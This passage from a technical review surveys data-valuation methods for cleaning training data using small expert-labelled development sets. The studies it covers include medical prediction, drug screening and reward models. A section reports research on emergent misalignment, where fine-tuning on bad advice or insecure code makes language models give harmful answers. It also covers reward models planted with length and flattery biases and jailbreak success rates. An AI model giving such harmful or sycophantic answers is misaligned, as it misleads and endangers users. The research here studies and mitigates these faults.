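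In *Data analysis with Shapley values for automatic subject selection*, Bloch and Friedrich (2021) had a dev set closer to the expert-annotated ideal, since its labels were clinical diagnoses. They wanted to predict which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease, using brain volumes from MRI, memory tests, age, sex and a genetic risk factor. A North American study, ADNI, provided 467 training, 108 dev and 144 test patients. An Australian study, AIBL, provided a second test set from a different population, but only 28 AIBL patients met the criteria.

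Bloch and Friedrich calculated Shapley values with two learning algorithms, random forest and logistic regression. They used the dev set again to decide how many of the lowest-valued patients to remove, and then trained two kinds of final model, each ten times. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, before and after removal:

| Values from | Final model | Patients removed | ADNI test | AIBL test |
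|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Random forest | 134 | 62.6 → 66.3 | 61.8 → 60.4 |
| Random forest | XGBoost | 133 | 62.0 → 65.9 | 60.0 → 61.8 |
| Logistic regression | Random forest | 340 | 62.6 → 65.5 | 61.8 → 61.1 |
| Logistic regression | XGBoost | 248 | 62.0 → 65.1 | 60.0 → 58.6 |

(XGBoost is another method that combines many decision trees.) All four selections improved accuracy on the ADNI test set by 3 or 4 points, which is four to six patients out of 144. These improvements are not independent, because all four were measured on the same patients. On AIBL, three of the four selections made results worse, but the largest change in either direction was equivalent to half a patient. A cohort of 28 is too small to show whether the improvement carries over to another population. Bloch and Friedrich say that the AIBL results were often similar to those without removal and call for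 larger cohorts.

Their results also show how misleading it is to choose the cut-off on the test set. They report the best test accuracy over all possible cut-offs and warn that it is optimistic. When patients were removed at random, the best accuracy with a random forest was 67.0%, from a model trained on the 18 remaining patients. By luck, that model beat every properly chosen selection in the table.

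No clinician re-examined the patients with low values, but Bloch and Friedrich describe one of them. Among the patients who had not developed Alzheimer's, a 65-year-old with poor memory scores and two copies of the risk gene had the lowest value under both algorithms. Those signs suggested the disease, but the patient's medium to high brain volumes suggested otherwise. A random forest trained on all the patients gave this one a 26% chance of progression. After Bloch and Friedrich removed 134 low-valued patients, including this one, the model wrongly predicted progression, with a probability of 80%.

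Some of that jump is unsurprising, because the first model had trained on this patient and the second had not. Still, "harmful" here seems to mean unusual. Removing unusual patients may give a simpler model that does better on typical ones, and Bloch and Friedrich note that the simpler models relied on fewer biologically implausible patterns. They also warn repeatedly of selection bias, since the model may describe only a subgroup. The label may also have been premature. Follow-up in the stable group ranged from 5 to 156 months, so some of these patients may have developed Alzheimer's later.

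### Checking marks in the laboratory

In drug discovery, data values can be checked against a second experiment, which is more objective than a second opinion. Laboratories first screen a large library of compounds quickly, which produces many false positives, and then screen the apparent hits again more carefully. In *Machine Learning-Driven Data Valuation for Optimizing High-Throughput Screening Pipelines*, Hesse, Boldini and Sieber (2024) calculated data values for 25 data sets from the first screen alone and used the second to see which hits were false.

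KNN-Shapley, which scored compounds against a validation set, was only slightly better than random at ranking false positives first, although it was the best method on 6 of the 25 data sets. A method based on decision trees did worse than random on almost half of the data sets when it used the validation set. Methods that measured each compound's influence on the model's prediction for that same compound did better and needed no validation set.

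Hesse and colleagues suggest that a false positive has too little effect on the predictions for other compounds for its score to stand out. Nearly all compounds are inactive, so one that wrongly looks active changes few predictions in the validation set. The problem is smaller with nearest neighbours because a single wrong example can change the result of a small vote. The X-ray study had more favourable conditions, with a balanced dev set and many errors of the same kind.

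### Building a dev set to expose one bias

A researcher can build a dev set to detect a particular fault, rather than rely on a general one to reveal whatever is wrong. Min and colleagues did this for human feedback. Their training data came from Anthropic's collection of conversations in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful of two responses. A reward model learns to predict such choices, and developers then use it to train a language model. If the crowdworkers tended to prefer long or flattering responses, the reward model would learn to give those responses higher scores.

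In one experiment they planted a length bias in 15,000 of these comparisons. They took a random fifth and made the longer response the winner wherever it had lost, which flipped 6.56% of all the labels. In another they planted a bias towards flattery, which flipped 4.17%. They had no objective measure of flattery, so two language models rated each response from 1 to 5. When two of the researchers rated 100 responses, their scores correlated at 0.56 with the language-model scores and at 0.62 with each other.

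The dev sets consist of other comparisons filtered from the same collection. "Concise" has the 2,629 in which the crowdworkers preferred the shorter response, and "Less Sycophantic" has 171 in which they preferred the less flattering one. The comparisons were selected using a token count or a language model's rating, and they keep their original crowdworker labels.

Min and colleagues then trained a reward model on the biased data and used influence functions to find training comparisons that raised the loss on the dev set. The influence scores detected the flipped labels with an AUROC of 0.80 for length and 0.711 for flattery. Methods based on the model's confidence, or on distance from the dev examples, reached at most 0.62. The influence scores also found more of the flipped labels than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did at the same false-positive rate.

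Even with an AUROC of 0.80, the detector produces many false positives for a person to check. To catch 80% of the labels flipped for length, it also has to mark a third of the unflipped ones, so fewer than 800 of the roughly 5,500 marked comparisons are flipped. For flattery, it has to mark more than half of the training set. The method is more useful at the top of its ranking, but it can't clean the whole data set on its own.

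The opposite dev set, "Verbose", has the 3,492 comparisons in which the crowdworkers preferred the longer response. Using it to look for length bias gave an AUROC of 0.202, almost exactly as far below chance as 0.80 is above it. The labels in both sets came from the same source and may have been equally accurate, but Concise favors short answers and Verbose favors long ones, so training data that counts as harmful under one counts as helpful under the other. A researcher who did not know which bias to look for would not have known which set to use. Using both sets together still detected the flipped labels, but less well than using Concise alone.

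### Correcting the marked labels

Min and colleagues also flipped the labels with the worst influence scores and retrained the reward model. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the length experiment, and the last column combines the two sets in proportion to their size:

| Training data | Concise | Verbose | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| With planted bias | 49.9 | 44.9 | 47.1 |
| Worst 3.28% flipped | 54.5 | 42.8 | 47.9 |
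| Worst 6.56% flipped | 59.4 | 40.8 | 48.8 |
| Worst 9.84% flipped | 64.1 | 38.1 | 49.3 |
| Original labels | 58.5 | 41.8 | 49.0 |

Accuracy on Concise rose by 14 points, to above its level with the original labels. Min and colleagues suggest that the extra flips removed some existing length bias from the data. But accuracy on Verbose fell below its original level, so the flips may instead have taught the model to prefer short answers. Accuracy across both sets rose by about 2 points. Concise was also used to choose which labels to flip, so the 14-point gain is a dev-set result that was not confirmed on fresh examples.

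Even the reward model trained on the original labels scored only 49.0% overall, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Something besides the planted bias must have been limiting these models, so the retraining results deserve less weight than the detection results.

The correction worked better for flattery. After the largest number of flips, the reward model got 28 more of the 171 Less Sycophantic comparisons right and 9 fewer of the 150 in the opposite set.

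### Marked but correct

A test on the original labels, without any planted errors, is closer to what a practitioner would do. Min and colleagues took the 100 comparisons with the worst influence scores and 100 at random. Four people, two of them authors, chose the more helpful and honest response in each without knowing the original label:

| | Original label wrong | Original label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
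| Marked using Concise | **47** | 38 | 15 |
| Random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Marked using Less Sycophantic | **55** | 36 | 9 |
| Random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

The marks clearly help reviewers find bad labels. They help more for length than for flattery, where a third of the random comparisons also looked wrong. "Wrong" means the reviewers preferred the other response. They had the same instructions as the original crowdworkers, and the study does not describe them as experts, so some of these are differences of opinion.

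Some of the 38 labels that were marked but right may have been marked because of estimation error, since influence scores are approximate. In other cases the longer answer may really have been better, for instance because the user had asked for detailed instructions. The shorter answer always wins on Concise, so learning from such a comparison would raise the dev loss even though the label is right and useful for training a model to prefer good answers. Recomputing the scores for these 38 against both sets together would help to separate the explanations, since a comparison that is harmful only because of length should score much better when long answers can also win.

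Flipping all 100 labels marked with Concise would correct 47 and introduce 38 errors, a net gain of only 9, so it is worth having a person review them first.

### An expert called Alice

Min and colleagues also simulated a case in which a little expert labelling guides a lot of non-expert labelling. They used responses from HelpSteer2, which people had rated for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A simulated expert, Alice, adds up the four ratings with the weights 1.04, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33, and prefers the response with the higher total. A simulated non-expert, Bob, does the same with other weights, such as 1.1, 1, 3.1 and 3. If one response scores a point higher than another on correctness but a point lower on both complexity and verbosity, Alice prefers it by 0.9, while Bob prefers the other by 5.

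Alice labels about 430 comparisons and Bob labels 8,218. They agree on roughly 73% of Bob's comparisons. The procedure trains a reward model on Bob's labels, calculates each label's influence on the loss for Alice's set, and splits the labels into a better and a worse half. A linear classifier then learns which weights best separate the halves, and Bob adopts those weights.

Across five versions of Bob, agreement with Alice rose by an average of 15.8% and the reward model's accuracy by an average of 2.2%. Two other ways of splitting the labels, based on distance from Alice's examples, made Bob worse. Even 50 of Alice's labels were enough for a good result.

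Min and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and the simulation makes the problem easier than it would be with people. Alice and Bob see the same correctness and coherence in every response and differ only in how much they care about each, whereas real experts often notice errors that others miss. Four numbers also describe their whole disagreement. All five versions of Bob reward verbosity while Alice penalises it, so length bias is again a large part of what the method has to find.

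### Why 50 examples can be enough, and when they won't be

The detection experiments gave a similar figure. The AUROC stopped improving at about 50 dev examples for length bias and about 100 for flattery. Statistical theory requires thousands of examples to judge each training point individually, but far fewer are enough with Concise because its examples all point the same way. Their gradients reinforce each other, so 50 examples can establish a single direction. The method then only has to measure how strongly each training label opposes that direction.

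A fault that shows up in few dev examples isn't reinforced in this way. Suppose crowdworkers reward a certain kind of bad medical advice, and 2% of the dev examples would reveal it. A random set of 50 contains one such example on average, and more than a third of these sets contain none. A larger general set would help, as would a special set like Concise, but someone has to suspect the fault before building a special set. Length is easy to suspect and can be measured by counting. The difference between 0.80 and 0.711 suggests that a vaguer fault is harder to detect, although the two experiments also differ in how many labels were flipped and which part of the collection they used.

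The dev set also has to resemble the training data. When Min and colleagues looked for the same length bias with 145 concise comparisons from HelpSteer2, the AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.620. HelpSteer2's prompts are more varied, and a newer model wrote its responses. The smaller size of the dev set is unlikely to explain the fall, since 50 examples from the original source were enough. An expert who writes fresh test cases instead of labelling a sample of the existing data could have the same problem.

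### Tracing misbehaviour to fine-tuning data

Recent work applies the same idea to faults in a language model's behavior. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as code with security holes, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and want to know which training examples cause it. The dev set in these studies consists of the model's own answers, which another language model usually labels.

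Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They asked it 44 questions, collected ten answers to each, and had a second model score the 440 answers from 0 to 9. They then estimated how much each training example had pushed the model towards its worse answers and away from its better ones. To check these estimates, they removed some of the examples they had singled out and retrained the model 12 times for each selection, but no person reviewed the examples themselves.

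With all the data, about 45% of answers were misaligned. Removing a random fifth hardly changed this. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The scores are therefore informative, but a drop of 5 points leaves most of the misalignment. The remaining examples were all bad advice too, and even a random 5% of the data misaligned a model about as much as the full set did.

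Every example was unsafe, so a reviewer looking for wrong or unsafe examples could not have produced this ranking. In a further test on an equal mix of good and bad advice, the safety classifier WildGuard told the two apart almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998 against 0.917 for influence scores. Filtering by influence nevertheless changed the model's behaviour at least as much as filtering with WildGuard. *Concept Influence* (2026), another study of emergent misalignment, also checked its rankings by retraining and likewise reports that some examples within a bad category do more damage than others.

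The 44 questions also served as the test, so the result could have come from overfitting. Paulo and colleagues repeated the valuation with half of the questions, tested on all of them, and got much the same result. They also found that scores based on one type of question, such as everyday advice, worked reasonably well for the others. This is decent evidence that the 44 questions captured something general about this model. However, scores from one model did not work as well for filtering another's data.

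Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, tried to separate 6,000 examples of insecure code from 6,000 closely matched secure ones. Their dev set was a small collection of harmful answers that the misaligned model had given to questions unrelated to programming. Claude had confirmed that the answers were harmful. Training examples scored high if their gradients resembled those of the harmful answers. The AUROC was 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model, so testing the method on one model would have given a developer a poor idea of how well it worked on the other.

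For a practical filter, the researchers used a much larger dev set of 43,469 unsafe responses from an existing safety collection. They removed one fifth of a 939,343-example fine-tuning set, choosing the examples that most resembled these responses. They then trained three small models on the rest and attacked them with text designed to break their safeguards. The attacks succeeded 37% of the time on the Qwen model, down from 47.7% with all the data, and success rates on the other two models fell by 7 or 8 points. Having a language model choose the least safe-looking fifth to remove made almost no difference to the Qwen model. Scores on general tests mostly held up.

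The removed examples include arithmetic word problems, simple programming exercises and solutions in which a piece of code had crashed. Reddy and colleagues wonder whether very direct answers teach a model to comply without hesitation, but they call the patterns suggestive and make no claim about cause. Human reviewers can't identify the cause by reading the examples, because they look harmless. Removing only the solutions with crashed code and retraining would be a more direct test, and Reddy and colleagues have released the data needed to run it.

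## Alternatives to relying on one development set

A team that doubts its dev set can score the training data without one, choose scores that allow for several possible targets, train on the expert labels directly, or keep the dev set and add checks. Each option protects against a different failure. For example, a method that uses no dev set can't overfit one, but it also makes no use of the experts' knowledge.

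### Cross-validation as the utility

Jahagirdar and colleagues replace the dev set with leave-one-out cross-validation. To find the utility of a subset $S$, they leave out each of its examples in turn, train on the others, and test the model on the example they left out:

$$u_{\text{CV}}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \mathrm{perf}_{i}\big(A(S \setminus \{i\})\big).$$

They then put this utility into the usual Shapley or Banzhaf formula.

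Without a shortcut, a subset of 500 examples would take 500 training runs, and a valuation needs thousands of subsets. Jahagirdar and colleagues therefore use regularised least squares, a regression with a penalty on large coefficients. Its prediction for a training example is a weighted sum of all the training labels. If $a_i$ is the weight on the example's own label $y_i$, the prediction without that example is

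$$f_{-i}(x_i) = \frac{f(x_i) - a_i y_i}{1 - a_i}.$$

Suppose the two classes are +1 and −1, and the full model predicts −0.2 for an example labelled −1, with $a_i = 0.6$. This prediction has the right sign, but without that example in training it would be $(-0.2 + 0.6)/0.4 = 1$, so the model was right only because it was trained on that label. One fit per subset gives the predictions with each example left out.

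Adding an example to a subset changes this utility in two ways. The example may change the predictions for the others, and it becomes a test case itself. Suppose the model gets 80 of 100 examples right, and a new one affects none of those predictions. Accuracy rises to 80.2% if the model predicts the new label correctly and falls to 79.2% if it doesn't. Testing on the new example helps to expose wrong labels, but it also counts against rare, correctly labeled examples that the model can't predict from the others.

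For linear regression, Jahagirdar and colleagues prove that the expected error of a Shapley value calculated this way is at most of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of training examples. For a dev set of $m$ examples, the corresponding rate is $1/\sqrt{m}$. With 10,000 training examples and 200 dev examples, $1/\sqrt{N}$ is about a seventh of $1/\sqrt{m}$. Small subsets have larger errors, of order $1/\sqrt{k}$ for $k$ examples, but the Shapley value averages over subset sizes, and the average of $1/\sqrt{k}$ over all sizes up to $N$ is about $2/\sqrt{N}$, so its error is still at most of order $1/\sqrt{N}$.

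The proof assumes that the training data, including their labels, are random draws from the target population. Jahagirdar and colleagues note that a mismatch between the two adds an error that doesn't shrink as the training set grows. The bound also doesn't account for the difference between least squares and the model someone wants to train.

### Mixed results on finding wrong labels

In their experiments, Jahagirdar and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels at random in nine data sets and used each kind of value to look for them. The table gives AUROCs:

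| Values | Cross-validation | Dev set | Training set as its own test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf, Census | 0.883 | 0.587 | 0.580 |
| Banzhaf, Pol | 0.897 | 0.933 | 0.392 |
| Banzhaf, average of nine data sets | 0.865 | 0.735 | 0.677 |
| Shapley, average of nine data sets | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.752 |

With Banzhaf values, cross-validation beat the dev set on seven of the nine data sets. With Shapley values, it did so on only two.

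The first two columns also use different models. The dev-set values came from logistic regression or a small neural network, and the cross-validation values from least squares with a Gaussian kernel, which responds strongly to nearby examples. Jahagirdar and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity helps it find wrong labels, so a dev set might have done better with the same kernel model. The last column is a fairer comparison for cross-validation because it also uses the kernel model, but tests it on its own training examples. Cross-validation was clearly better on average, so leaving the test examples out of training does help.

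The dev sets in this experiment were as large as the training sets. A dev set of only a few hundred expert labels would probably have done worse with a large training set. But better detection didn't lead to better models. When Jahagirdar and colleagues used the Banzhaf values as training weights, the values computed on the dev set gave the more accurate model on seven of the nine data sets, usually by less than a percentage point.

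### Out-of-bag scores

A method that needs less computation takes its scores from a random forest. A random forest is a form of bagging, which trains many models on random samples of the training set and combines their predictions. Each sample is as large as the training set but drawn with replacement, so some examples appear more than once and others not at all. On average, a sample leaves out about 37% of the examples, which *A Machine Learning Alternative to P-values* (2017) calls the out-of-bag data.

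Kwon and Zou (2023), in *Data-OOB*, score each training example by how often the models that never saw it predict its label:

$$\phi_i^{\text{oob}} = \frac{\text{number of models trained without } i \text{ that predict } y_i}{\text{number of models trained without } i}.$$

In a forest of 800 trees, about 294 evaluate each example. If 280 of those predict "harmless mole" for a picture labelled "melanoma", that picture's score is at most 0.05. The calculation needs only one random forest and took less than 2.25 hours on one processor for a million examples with 100 features.

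Kwon and Zou flipped 10% of the labels in 12 data sets, split each method's scores into two clusters, and marked the examples in the lower cluster as mislabelled. With 1,000 training examples, Data-OOB had the best F1 on eight of the data sets. The other methods included KNN-Shapley and Data Shapley, which used 100 development examples. Data-OOB's F1 ranged from 0.30 on one data set to 0.96 on another, so it sometimes detected mislabelled examples poorly even where it beat the other methods. Kwon and Zou also tested models trained on the selected data on 3,000 fresh examples. On the Pol data, removing low-scoring examples from a training set of 10,000 raised accuracy from 87.9% to 90.9%.

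An out-of-bag score measures how easy a label is to predict, not how much the example helps. The hundredth ordinary picture of a mole gets a high score even if the model could do without it. This would explain why Jahagirdar and colleagues found that Data-OOB was better than cross-validation at finding wrong labels on all seven data sets, but cross-validation gave more useful training weights on six of them. Removing the highest-scoring examples first ought to damage a model quickly, but with Data-OOB it did slightly less damage than random removal on three of six data sets.

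(The size of Data-OOB's lead in detection is uncertain. Jahagirdar and colleagues say they flipped 20% of the labels for that comparison, but their cross-validation figures match the ones from the 10% experiment.)

Kwon and Zou point out that duplicates are another weakness. If a mislabelled picture appears twice, a model trained without one copy may still have learned the wrong label from the other. Exact copies are easy to delete, but near-copies are harder to find.

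Cleanlab, an open-source package for finding errors in data, offers another score that needs no dev set. It calculates KNN-Shapley values with the training set as its own test set. An example must not count as its own neighbour, because it would always vote for its own label. The package rescales the values so that 0.5 is neutral and anything lower means estimated harm. If 999 of 1,000 examples share a label and the other one is mislabelled, the mislabelled example would typically score within 0.001 of neutral. The ranking is therefore more informative than the size of the scores.

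### Valuing the variety of the data

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Validation Free and Replication Robust Volume-based Data Valuation*, ignore labels as well as the dev set. They value a collection by how widely its features vary, using

$$\mathrm{Vol}(X) = \sqrt{\det(X^\top X)},$$

where each row of $X$ holds the features of one example. Two records with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a volume of 1. Adding a copy of the first raises it to about 1.41, so a dishonest seller could gain by copying. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues divide the feature space into small cubes, replace the records in each cube with their average, and give only a limited bonus for extra records. At one setting they suggest, copying can raise a collection's volume by no more than about 10%.

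More variety doesn't always make a better model. Xu and colleagues prove that it lowers the error of a linear regression with only one feature. With several features, they show that the more varied data can do worse for some labels. In simulations with up to ten features, the more varied of two data sets gave the lower error more than half the time, but picking one at random would succeed half the time. A typing error can also look like variety. If someone enters a third record in the example as (10, 0) instead of (1, 0), the volume rises to about 10.

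Xu and colleagues show that stability is a clear advantage of their volume-based values. They valued used-car data from three sources against two dev sets containing different makes of car. Leave-one-out values changed a lot between the two and Shapley values changed less, while the volume-based values stayed the same because they don't use a dev set. That stability would help parties who can't agree on a dev set, but a dealer in Audis and a dealer in Toyotas have good reason to value the same data differently. DAVED also ignores labels, but it does take account of the buyer's own cases.

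### When the target is uncertain

Sometimes nobody knows which population the dev set should represent. A group of hospitals may train a model together before other hospitals join, and a data seller may have to set a price before meeting the buyers. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Data Valuation*, value data for the worst case among a range of possible targets:

$$R(f) = \sup_{Q:\,\chi^2(Q,P) \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x), y(x))\big].$$

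Here $P$ is the distribution the training data come from, $y(x)$ is the true label, and the $\chi^2$ condition limits how far the target $Q$ can differ from $P$.

Suppose the model errs on 10% of patients in one group and 30% in another, and each group makes up half the patients. Its average error is 20%. With $\varepsilon = 0.16$, the harder group's share can rise to 70%, which gives a worst-case error of 24%. A training example that helps with the harder group is therefore worth more under the worst case than under the average.

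Lin and colleagues can't calculate this worst case directly, because they don't know $P$ or the right $\varepsilon$. Instead, they measure how far the trained model moves when they remove an example, and prove that removing it can't raise the worst-case error by more than a multiple of this distance plus a sampling term. A small movement therefore limits the example's possible value, but a large one doesn't show that the example is valuable, because it may have moved the model in a bad direction. For instance, a wrong label among many correct ones could move the model a long way and get a high score. The theory rules this out by assuming that every training label is correct.

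Lin and colleagues report better results than existing methods for selecting and removing data in tasks such as predicting house prices and hospital stays for diabetes. The protection covers only changes in the proportions of cases already in the training population $P$, so a kind of patient who never appears in $P$ can't appear in $Q$.

*Eigen-Value* (2026) adds a term to an existing score to account for new domains, such as a move from photographs to sketches. The term uses only the features of the training data. It gives more credit to examples that vary in directions where the rest of the data vary little, and less to examples in the dominant direction. The derivation assumes that each feature keeps the same variance in the new domain and that only the correlations between features change.

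The improvement over a strong base method was small. In one test, the researchers removed the half of the CIFAR-10 images with the highest scores, trained on the rest, and tested on corrupted images. Lower accuracy is better here, because it means that the method had identified useful images:

| Base method | Alone | With the added term |
|---|---|---|
| KNN-Shapley | 38.8% | 38.6% |
| Data-OOB | 44.6% | 43.6% |
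| LAVA | 46.3% | 43.9% |
| Random removal | 47.0% | |

This test shows whether the top half was useful, but not whether the lowest-scoring images were harmful, which matters more to someone cleaning data.

A team can use its existing dev set to try several target class mixes without a new method. If the utility is accuracy and the software has saved each training example's value on each dev example, the analyst can reweight the dev examples to match each mix and average again. In the earlier example, a typical training point raised recall for its own class by 0.4 percentage points and lowered it for the other class by 0.3. This point is harmful when its class makes up less than 43% of the target. If the clinic expects a share between 30% and 60%, the point could help or hurt, so the analyst has no good reason to delete it. Points that are harmful across the whole range are safer to remove.

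### Errors that most of the training labels share

Scores that do not use expert labels cannot correct a mistake that most of the training labels share. Suppose a web search returns 100 pictures of an unusual kind of melanoma, and 80 of them are labelled "harmless mole". A model trained on some of these pictures will usually predict "harmless mole" for the rest. Data-OOB therefore gives the 80 wrong labels scores near 1 and the 20 correct labels scores near 0. Deleting the lowest-scoring pictures would remove the only ones that could teach the model to recognise this melanoma. Cross-validation has the same problem. Volume does not use the labels, and the robust method of Lin and colleagues assumes they are correct.

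A dev set with a few expert-labelled melanomas of this kind would reverse the ranking. Experts are most useful for errors like these, because the training data alone is often enough to reveal scattered mistakes. The tests of cross-validation and Data-OOB both used randomly flipped labels, so they measured performance on scattered mistakes.

The nearest evidence on shared errors comes from weak supervision, in which people label training data with rules such as "if the review contains 'awful', call it negative". Such rules repeat the same mistakes. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained language models on rule-labelled data for eight tasks. When they chose the training settings with a clean validation set, the models clearly outperformed the rules. When they used a validation set labelled by the same rules, the models were barely better than the rules and no better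 than models with randomly chosen settings. Although this experiment chose settings instead of scoring examples, the difficulty is the same, because labels that repeat the training errors are a poor guide to which model is right.

An out-of-bag score and a dev-set score may be more useful together than separately. If a group of similar training examples scores well on the first and badly on the second, either their labels share an error or the dev set is unrepresentative. An expert can often tell which by looking at a few of the examples.

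### Training on the expert labels

The most direct use of 400 expert labels is to train on them. Zhu, Shen and colleagues took the clean validation sets that other methods had used to guide training on noisy labels, and fine-tuned a pretrained language model on those examples alone. This beat all the more elaborate methods in almost every case.

Those validation sets held hundreds or thousands of examples, so Zhu, Shen and colleagues repeated the comparison with fewer. COSINE, one of the best methods for noisy labels, did better than fine-tuning on the clean examples when there were fewer than five per class. With ten per class, fine-tuning was already better on three of the four text classification tasks. To beat COSINE at classifying the relation between two things in a sentence, fine-tuning needed 10 to 20 examples per class. To beat it at finding names in text, fine-tuning needed 50 sentences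 on one data set and 400 on another.

One of the methods Zhu, Shen and colleagues tested, L2R, closely resembles data valuation because it adjusts the weight of each noisy training example to lower the loss on the clean validation set. They compared it with a simple procedure that trains on all the noisy data first and then on the clean examples. They also let L2R train on the clean examples at the end. The simple procedure matched or beat L2R on every task, even with five clean examples per class. L2R gained little from the extra training and got worse on two tasks, perhaps because it had already used most of the information in those examples.

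This is a serious challenge to using a dev set for valuation, though an indirect one, since the study didn't test Shapley values or influence functions. Its tasks were also fairly easy for a pretrained model. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, repeated the comparison on text tasks with more classes, less balanced classes or a need for expert knowledge. They reproduced the earlier results on the old tasks but got different ones on the new. The table gives accuracy, except for the contract task, where it gives F1 averaged over the classes:

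| Task | Clean examples | Clean only | Rule-labelled data, then clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between chemicals and proteins (10 classes) | 100 | 0.504 | 0.625 |
| | 803 | 0.773 | 0.778 |
| Requests to a voice assistant (18 classes) | 127 | 0.753 | 0.811 |
| | 1,016 | 0.883 | 0.882 |
| Unfair terms in online contracts (9 classes) | 50 | 0.165 | 0.345 |
| | 200 | 0.347 | 0.582 |

The noisy data helped a lot when there were about 100 clean examples and hardly at all when there were 800 to 1,000. The contract task is an exception, because a gap remained at 200 clean examples, the largest number available. Zhang and colleagues elsewhere put this gap at about 5 points, so its exact size is unclear. More than 90% of the task's sentences belong to one class, so a small clean set contains very few examples of each unfair term. For two other tasks, with 31 and 77 classes, training on clean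 labels alone took more than 1,000 examples to catch up.

The comparison slightly favours the noisy data, because the people writing the rules looked at other clean examples, 250 for the 31-class task and 24 for the contract task. After Zhang and colleagues improved the rules for the chemistry task with advice from a neuroscience student, the number of clean examples needed to match the combined procedure's F1 rose from about 800 to about 1,600.

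An expert set of a few hundred examples is therefore often too small to replace a large noisy training set, but large enough to be worth training on. Any valuation project should compare its result with training on the expert labels alone and with training on all the noisy data followed by the expert labels. None of the studies above measures the gain from using valuation to select the noisy data before the final training on expert labels. That gain is probably largest when the noisy data contain whole groups of bad examples and the expert set covers too few cases to correct their effect afterwards.

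Valuation also serves purposes that training on the expert labels can't. A hospital may want to correct a data set that others will use, and a developer may want to find which data source caused a fault. Both need scores for individual examples or sources, which a better model alone would not provide.

### Separate labels for separate jobs

For a team that does keep a dev set, the best-established safeguard is to use separate expert labels for scoring, choosing the cut-off and final testing. With 400 labels, it might split them 200, 100 and 100. If the team considers ten cut-offs, the earlier formula limits the gap between measured and true accuracy to 0.16 on the cut-off set and 0.12 on the final test set, at 95% confidence. These margins are wide, but they hold however badly the scores overfit the 200 scoring labels.

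Bloch and Friedrich used part of this design, as did Engstrom and colleagues, but neither study measured how much a separate set for choosing settings helps.

The team can get more from a small test set by comparing two models on the same examples. Suppose the models trained on selected and unselected data disagree on 10 of 100 test cases, and the first is right on 8 of them and the second is right on the other 2. The gain is 6 percentage points with a standard error of about 3, compared with about 5 or 6 if each model had its own test set of that size. The team can also split the annotated examples in half, score the training data with one half and test on the other, then swap the halves and repeat. This uses every label for both scoring and testing, but the two rounds select different training data, so their average result measures the selection procedure rather than the final data set.

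### Intervals on the values

Resampling the dev set shows which training examples' values depend on just a few dev examples. The analyst draws a new dev set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, recalculates the values, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of a training example's recalculated values form an approximate 95% interval. If several photographs come from one patient, the analyst should draw patients instead of photographs.

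In the nearest-neighbour example with the label "minus" on d2, training point B had a value of −1/6 on one dev example and 1 on the other. A quarter of the resamples contain the first dev example twice, and B is harmful in those, which is a useful warning because its average of 5/12 looks healthy. For a data set of normal size, the analyst could record how often each training example falls in the lowest tenth and send only those that regularly do for review.

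This technique is borrowed, and its coverage for data values still needs testing. A test could calculate intervals from one dev set and count how often they contain the values calculated from a much larger one. Jahagirdar and colleagues' experiment with five dev sets of 200 records gives some reason to expect intervals to help, since many of the records whose values changed sign would probably have had intervals that included zero. Intervals can't show that the dev set represents the wrong population or that most of the expert labels share a mistake, because every resample has the same problem.

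### A holdout that gives limited answers

Teams rarely use a test set only once. They try a cut-off, check the result, change something and try again, so each result influences the next choice. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduces a way to reuse a holdout set (data kept back for checking). The analyst can work freely with one data set, but only a program has access to the holdout.

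The program handles each question in the same way:

1. The analyst submits something to measure, such as a model's accuracy.
2. The program compares the average on the analyst's data with the average on the holdout.
3. If the two are close, it only confirms that they are.
4. If they are far apart, it returns a value with random noise added.

The analyst learns very little about the holdout from a confirmation, and the noise hides the details of the other answers. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions the program can safely answer grows exponentially with the holdout's size, as long as the number of overfitted results grows no faster than the square of the holdout's size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats this quadratic limit as a weakness and proposes a method for confirming a wider range of findings before publication.

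Neither paper covers data valuation, and small expert sets are a difficult case. A selection made with the dev set is likely to score better on it than on the holdout, so the program would often have to give the more revealing kind of answer. With 200 holdout labels, accuracy has a standard error of about 3 percentage points before any added noise. The program couldn't reliably separate two cut-offs that differ by 1 point, and it would be useless for measuring marginal contributions of 0.0003.

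A simpler idea in the same paper suits small projects better. Dwork and colleagues show that an analyst who receives only short answers can't adapt their choices much to the holdout set. Ten yes-or-no answers can lead to at most 1,024 different final choices, even if each question depends on the answers before it. With 200 holdout examples, the union bound then limits the gap to 0.16, about the same as for 1,000 cut-offs fixed in advance. A colleague could keep the holdout labels and answer only whether a model beats the current one by at least 2 points. The team would have to set the number of questions before starting.

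### Expert review and written records

Expert review has the best direct evidence in data valuation of any check on a dev set, including the radiologists' review in Tang and colleagues' X-ray study. Reviewing a random group alongside the group flagged by the scores, as that study did, is worth the extra labels because it shows whether the scores are better than chance.

Expert review of low-scoring examples takes time that could have gone into a larger development set, but it also produces new trusted labels. Zhu, Shen and colleagues found that clean labels helped most when a good share of them contradicted the noisy ones, and that performance fell substantially once more than about 70% of them agreed with the noisy ones. This suggests correcting a low-scoring example and training on it, where possible, instead of deleting it. The corrected examples shouldn't go into the test set, because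 they were selected by score and don't represent the population.

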